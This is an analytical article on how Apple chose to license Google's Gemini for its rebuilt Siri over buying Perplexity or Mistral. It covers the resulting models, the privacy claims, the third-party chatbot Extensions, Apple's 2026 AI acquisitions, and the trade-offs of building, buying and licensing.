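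Perplexity was also close to a broad agreement to supply AI features to Samsung, Apple's biggest smartphone competitor. Gurman called this a possible "major snag", and Siegler thought it might be the biggest problem of all. If Apple had bought Perplexity, it would have had to honour the agreement or negotiate a way out. That would have been awkward, but supply contracts can expire or be renegotiated, so it looks more like a reason to wait or pay a lower price than a reason never to buy.

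Siegler also doubted that Perplexity's outspoken chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, would fit in at Apple. Apple does not usually do business the way Perplexity did that August, when the startup offered $34.5 billion for Google's Chrome browser, more than twice its own valuation in June.

Mistral had a different drawback. It presented itself as Europe's alternative to the American AI companies, and customers who had chosen it for that reason might have left if Apple had bought it. Losing them would have mattered little if Apple only wanted the engineers, but $10 billion was a lot to pay for engineers alone.

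The argument for buying was mostly about staffing. Gurman wrote that Perplexity would bring AI talent and might make later recruitment easier, at a time when Apple was losing researchers to competitors. Martin Peers wrote in *Why Tim Cook Is Right to Avoid Big Acquisitions* that Apple's shareholders would be fortunate if Cook refused again. Apple had cheaper options for both models and search, which makes his conclusion easier to defend, though those options did nothing to stop researchers from leaving.

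### What became of the two companies

Both companies stayed independent and became much more expensive. Perplexity's valuation reached $20 billion within a few months of the reports about Apple, going by the dates in International Business Times' *Nvidia Could Double Down on Perplexity. AI Startup Seeks $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* (2026). In August 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $30 billion. According to Huxiu, Nvidia had first considered paying billions to license some of Perplexity's technology and hire some of its staff.

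Huxiu also puts Perplexity's annualised revenue at more than $750 million in August, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year, and credits the growth to Perplexity Computer, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The company still planned to list its shares in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file*). It remains on good enough terms with Apple to have been featured in the launch of the M6 Mac mini (Hall, 2026, *Perplexity launches privacy-minded 'hybrid compute' AI feature for Mac*).

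Mistral's value rose almost as fast. By June 2026 it was discussing a valuation of about €20 billion, nearly double that of the previous September, according to Dina's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (2026). Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported the completed deal on 8 September. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives the new valuation as more than €21 billion, names Samsung as the lead investor and does not list Apple among the others.

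Both companies would probably have looked cheap as investments at their 2025 prices, but that does not make them good acquisitions for Apple. Part of the increase in their valuations is new money from investors, and Perplexity's growth came from a product it launched as an independent company in February 2026, which Apple might never have released.

Apple does not appear to have returned to either company with a bid. The Information reported in July 2026 that Apple was again consulting bankers about acquisitions, this time of AI chip start-ups, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple reportedly pursuing AI chip company acquisitions* (2026).

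## What did Apple do instead, and what does that show about building, buying and licensing?

Apple licensed Google's technology and used it to develop its own models, which run the Siri it released in September 2026. It also kept buying AI companies, but none that makes large language models. This combination gave Apple a much better Siri at a reported price well below Anthropic's, but made it more dependent on a competitor.

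### The agreement with Google

Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" on 12 January 2026. According to their joint statement, published by Google (2026), the next generation of Apple's own AI models, called Apple Foundation Models, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would power a more personal Siri that year and run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

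The statement gives no price. The figure of about $1 billion a year in Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) comes from Bloomberg's own earlier reporting, and neither company has confirmed it. The developer Michael Tsai collected reactions to that figure in *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute*. Gruber calculated that it was only 5% of what Google pays Apple for search traffic, and wondered why Google had agreed to so little. Another commentator suggested that Apple could deduct the fee from Google's search payments. If the companies did link the two deals, $1 billion may not reflect what Gemini cost Apple.

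Apple had few alternatives left by then. Anthropic wanted far more money, and OpenAI had reportedly decided not to become Apple's model supplier. Bloomberg's sources described Gemini as a bridge to Apple's own models. In November 2025 they said Apple was working on a model with about 1 trillion parameters and hoped to have it ready as early as 2026. Apple has not confirmed this plan, and it signed a multi-year deal with Google, so it probably did not expect to be independent soon.

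### The models behind the new Siri

Apple presented the new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. According to Apple (2026), it could do what the company had promised in 2024, including searching a user's messages and acting inside apps. Siri AI can also hold a long conversation and answer general questions from the web, as ChatGPT does.

It relies on five models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google":

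| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer, more powerful devices | Natural-sounding voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's own servers | Most requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's own servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

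Stan wrote in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (2026) that the new Siri runs on a 1.2-trillion-parameter model in Google's cloud. Apple says that only Cloud Pro runs there, and it does not give that model's size. Apple may have had little choice about the location. The Information reported in May that Apple had struggled to run Google's largest models on its own servers, which use Mac chips (summarised on Tsai's page).

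A program called the System Orchestrator selects a model for each request. If someone asks when their mother's flight lands, it can search the phone's index of personal content for the flight, then pass the question to a model on the device or on a server, depending on the question's difficulty. For current events, Siri uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service. Federighi said Apple had been building it for several years, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

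### What happens to user data

Federighi told journalists in June that requests were "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). He also said Apple used none of the models Google provides to its own customers.

For requests that go to Google's data centres, the promise depends on Apple's control of the software. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. It relies on security checks from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak data if compromised. These protections are serious, but not all were in place when Federighi spoke. Apple said it would phase in the full set over the summer.

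There also seems to be an exception for people who agree to share their data. In October, MacRumors reported that test software for the Apple TV had a setting that would let Apple "collect and use your text and audio interactions with Siri" to improve its models. It is normal to ask users for this, but it means "never stored" does not describe everyone's requests.

### Part built, part licensed

Google's contribution included distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and then refined them with "outputs from Gemini frontier models". He gave less detail about how Apple made the fifth, Cloud Pro, saying only that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five as distilled from Gemini.

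Apple did a good deal of the work itself, including some that a company simply reselling Gemini would not have needed to do. Core Advanced, for example, has 20 billion parameters, too many to fit in a phone's working memory, so Apple's researchers found a way to keep the full model in the phone's storage and load only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that a request needs.

It is less clear who made the core of the models. Apple says that all five came from a common starting model and that it greatly expanded the first stage of training, using TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. Apple does not say how much of the starting model came from Gemini. The phrase "based on" in the January statement makes Google's share sound large, while Federighi's remarks in June made it sound small. Both descriptions could be accurate, and Apple had an obvious reason to prefer the second when introducing a product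 under its own name.

The agreement is therefore partly licensing and partly building. Apple paid for access to a stronger model and used it to improve models that Apple runs and can adapt. This is closer to building than the plan it discussed with Anthropic, in which Claude would have run Siri.

### Letting users choose another chatbot

Apple also planned to open its software to more chatbots. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported on 5 May that users would be able to pick outside AI services for tasks such as writing text and making images, and that Apple was working on something similar for Siri.

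The feature is called Extensions. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* explains that an AI company would add support for it to its own iPhone app. Someone with the Claude app could then choose Claude in place of ChatGPT, and Siri would use a different voice for Claude's answers so that users knew which chatbot was replying. Like the ChatGPT arrangement, Extensions hands requests to a chatbot, but it is open to any company.

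Extensions would give Anthropic the visibility it could not get from a hidden role inside Siri. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* puts the potential audience at more than 1.5 billion devices. The real number is smaller, because Apple Intelligence does not work on iPhones older than the iPhone 15 Pro.

Apple did not mention Extensions in its June presentation, although Gurman reported that it had already discussed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Apple World Today (2026), he attributed the delay partly to Apple's campaign against the Digital Markets Act, a European Union law that requires the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors. Apple would presumably find it harder to argue that opening Siri is dangerous if it had just opened it voluntarily.

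*A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (Kundu, 2026) describes how a programmer known as pdfu got part of the code in iOS 27 working on a Mac in September and found two separate systems. One lets Siri hand requests to another company's assistant. In a demonstration, Siri passed Claude a request to make a spreadsheet file, which Siri could not do itself. The other system could replace the server model behind Siri with another company's. This second system matters more for Apple's bargaining position because it would make leaving Google easier. But working code doesn't show that Apple has a replacement model or a contract for one.

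### What people could use by December 2026

Siri AI reached the public in English on 14 September. Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple announced more languages on 26 October, and an update released that day let Siri recall earlier conversations.

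Siri AI still had large gaps in availability and features. Apple said in June that it would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China. MacRumors reported that a test version of iOS 27.3, released on 3 November, brought Apple Intelligence to China. AppleInsider expected Siri's fuller control of Apple's own apps to take several more months (*Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027*, 2026).

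Extensions was not available to users in September, and Apple does not appear to have released it since. The iOS 27.3 test version lets developers connect their apps to Siri AI, according to Cult of Mac's *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026). That feature allows Siri to use other companies' apps, whereas Extensions would allow other companies' chatbots to answer for Siri.

### Apple's acquisitions in 2026

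Apple's biggest AI purchase of 2026 was Q.ai, an Israeli start-up working on ways to understand whispered speech and tiny facial movements. The Financial Times put the price at close to $2 billion, which would make it Apple's second-largest acquisition, after Beats. Its other AI purchases that year were Huxe, which made an app for personalised audio briefings; Samplab, which made AI tools for musicians; and Ascend.io, which automated the handling of business data. Apple does not appear to have disclosed what it paid for the three.

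The last three fit Apple's old preference for small deals. Q.ai was too expensive to fit, and the purchase shows that Apple was willing to spend billions on an AI start-up if it wanted the technology enough. In other ways, Q.ai was a typical Apple purchase. It offered a specific technology that Apple could build into headphones or other devices, and its founder had already sold Apple a company whose 3D sensors helped lead to Face ID. Perplexity and Mistral were whole businesses with their own products, and Apple seems to have been avoiding that kind of company more than a high price. This also fits Federighi's confidence in Apple's own engineers.

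John Ternus, previously head of hardware, succeeded Cook as chief executive in September, and Steve Smith replaced Perica as head of acquisitions in October. Apple had bought Q.ai in January, under Cook and Perica, so the purchase is weak evidence about what their successors will do.

### How the three options compare

Apple has tried building, buying and licensing with Siri. In 2010 it bought the start-up that created the assistant, and it put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011.

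| | Build | Buy | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff and computing, with no public total | $10 billion for Mistral or $14 billion for Perplexity, at 2025 valuations | A reported $1 billion a year for Gemini |
| Speed | Apple missed its own target for the 2024 features | 18 months from buying Siri to releasing it | About 18 months from testing outside models to releasing Siri AI |
| Control of data | Full | Full | Strong on servers running Apple's software, weaker in a hand-off |
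| Dependence on a rival | Low for the model itself | Low with Mistral, higher with Perplexity | High |
| Switching supplier | No supplier to replace | Difficult after paying billions | Possible, if another company offers acceptable terms |
| Keeping staff | Gives researchers a reason to stay | Brings in new people, who may leave | Can drive away the company's own researchers |

Licensing looks like by far the cheapest option, but Apple still pays for the others. It employs its own model researchers and has to run the models for a very large number of people. 9to5Mac reported that some Siri AI features have usage limits because they need powerful server models, and that most paid iCloud+ plans allow more use. Apple's total research spending also rose by more than $11 billion in a year, according to a MacRumors headline in November. That spending covers everything from chips to headsets, but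 next to the increase, a $1 billion licence looks like a modest addition to Apple's costs rather than a substitute for them.

Licensing was not especially fast either. Apple and Google announced their deal in January 2026, and *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* forecast the first results for that spring, but Siri AI came out in September. Some of that time went into rebuilding Siri, which Apple would have had to do whichever model it used. Tsai had warned in 2025 that Siri's main problem was slow and unreliable infrastructure, and that Gemini might not fix it.

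Apple's purchase of Siri shows that acquired staff may not stay. Two of the start-up's three founders had left Apple by the end of 2012, and they later sold their next assistant, Viv, to Samsung. Buying Mistral would have given Apple many skilled researchers at once, but they could have left too. Licensing caused a problem with existing staff in 2025, when Apple's researchers took its interest in Claude as a judgement on their work. The arrangement with Google may be easier on them because they still build the models, but it is too early to tell whether more of them will stay.

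### How much power does Google have over Apple?

In *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, Olson (2026) argues that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor, as well as its own AI assistant. When the agreement runs out, Google could raise the price or keep its best models for itself.

Apple's technical results suggest that a sudden break would hurt less than this implies. Four of the five models run on Apple's own chips. In Apple's tests, graders preferred the answers of the main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, on 64.7% of prompts and those of its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. Cloud Pro, which needs Google's data centres, improved overall satisfaction with text answers by only about another 10%. These tests don't directly measure the complex, multi-step tasks Apple built Cloud Pro for, so losing it could matter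 more than that figure suggests. It is also not publicly known whether Apple could keep using models refined with Gemini after the agreement ended.

Olson's concern is stronger over several years. AI models improve quickly, and if Apple's next generation of models also has to learn from Gemini, Apple will need Google's cooperation each time. Apple has some leverage because Google wants to remain the default search engine on the iPhone. A sudden break is unlikely because each company can hurt the other, but Google could still charge more.

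Federico Viticci defended Apple's choice of Google in MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul* (November 2025). He argued that Apple wanted Siri to answer questions from the web, and that only Google had both an excellent model and its own search index (the catalogue of web pages that a search engine consults). Anthropic relied on another company's index, Perplexity had an index but did not train models, and Mistral had no index and a weaker model than Claude.

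This was a sensible reading of the reports at the time, but the finished product counts against it. Federighi said in June that Apple does not use Google Search "or anything like that" as the foundation of Siri's knowledge. If Apple was going to supply the web information itself, Anthropic's lack of an index was not a serious obstacle. Apple had also preferred Claude earlier in 2025. Viticci's other argument, that $1 billion a year was a very good price for such a model, is more convincing, provided the figure is right.

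### Does choosing Google undermine the case against Meta?

Google, like Meta, makes most of its money from advertising. Apple's agreement with Google would be hard to explain if Apple had refused Meta in 2024 only because it distrusted advertising companies.

However, the two deals differ in how they handle user data. Meta's chatbot would probably have received people's questions. Google supplies technology for models that run under Apple's control, and AppleInsider (2026) reported that Google had confirmed it would not get Apple users' data. Apple could therefore object to the Meta deal and still consistently accept Google's.

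Extensions is a better test, because it would let Siri send questions to Google's Gemini chatbot, much as Meta had proposed for its own chatbot. In June 2024, the same month that Bloomberg reported Apple's privacy objection to Meta, Federighi said publicly that Apple hoped to add Gemini as a choice alongside ChatGPT. Apple may have thought that Google would accept stricter limits on using people's questions, or that Google's record was better than Meta's. But Apple can't have objected to every advertising company as a chatbot partner, so its doubts about Meta's product and its long feud with Meta probably mattered as well.
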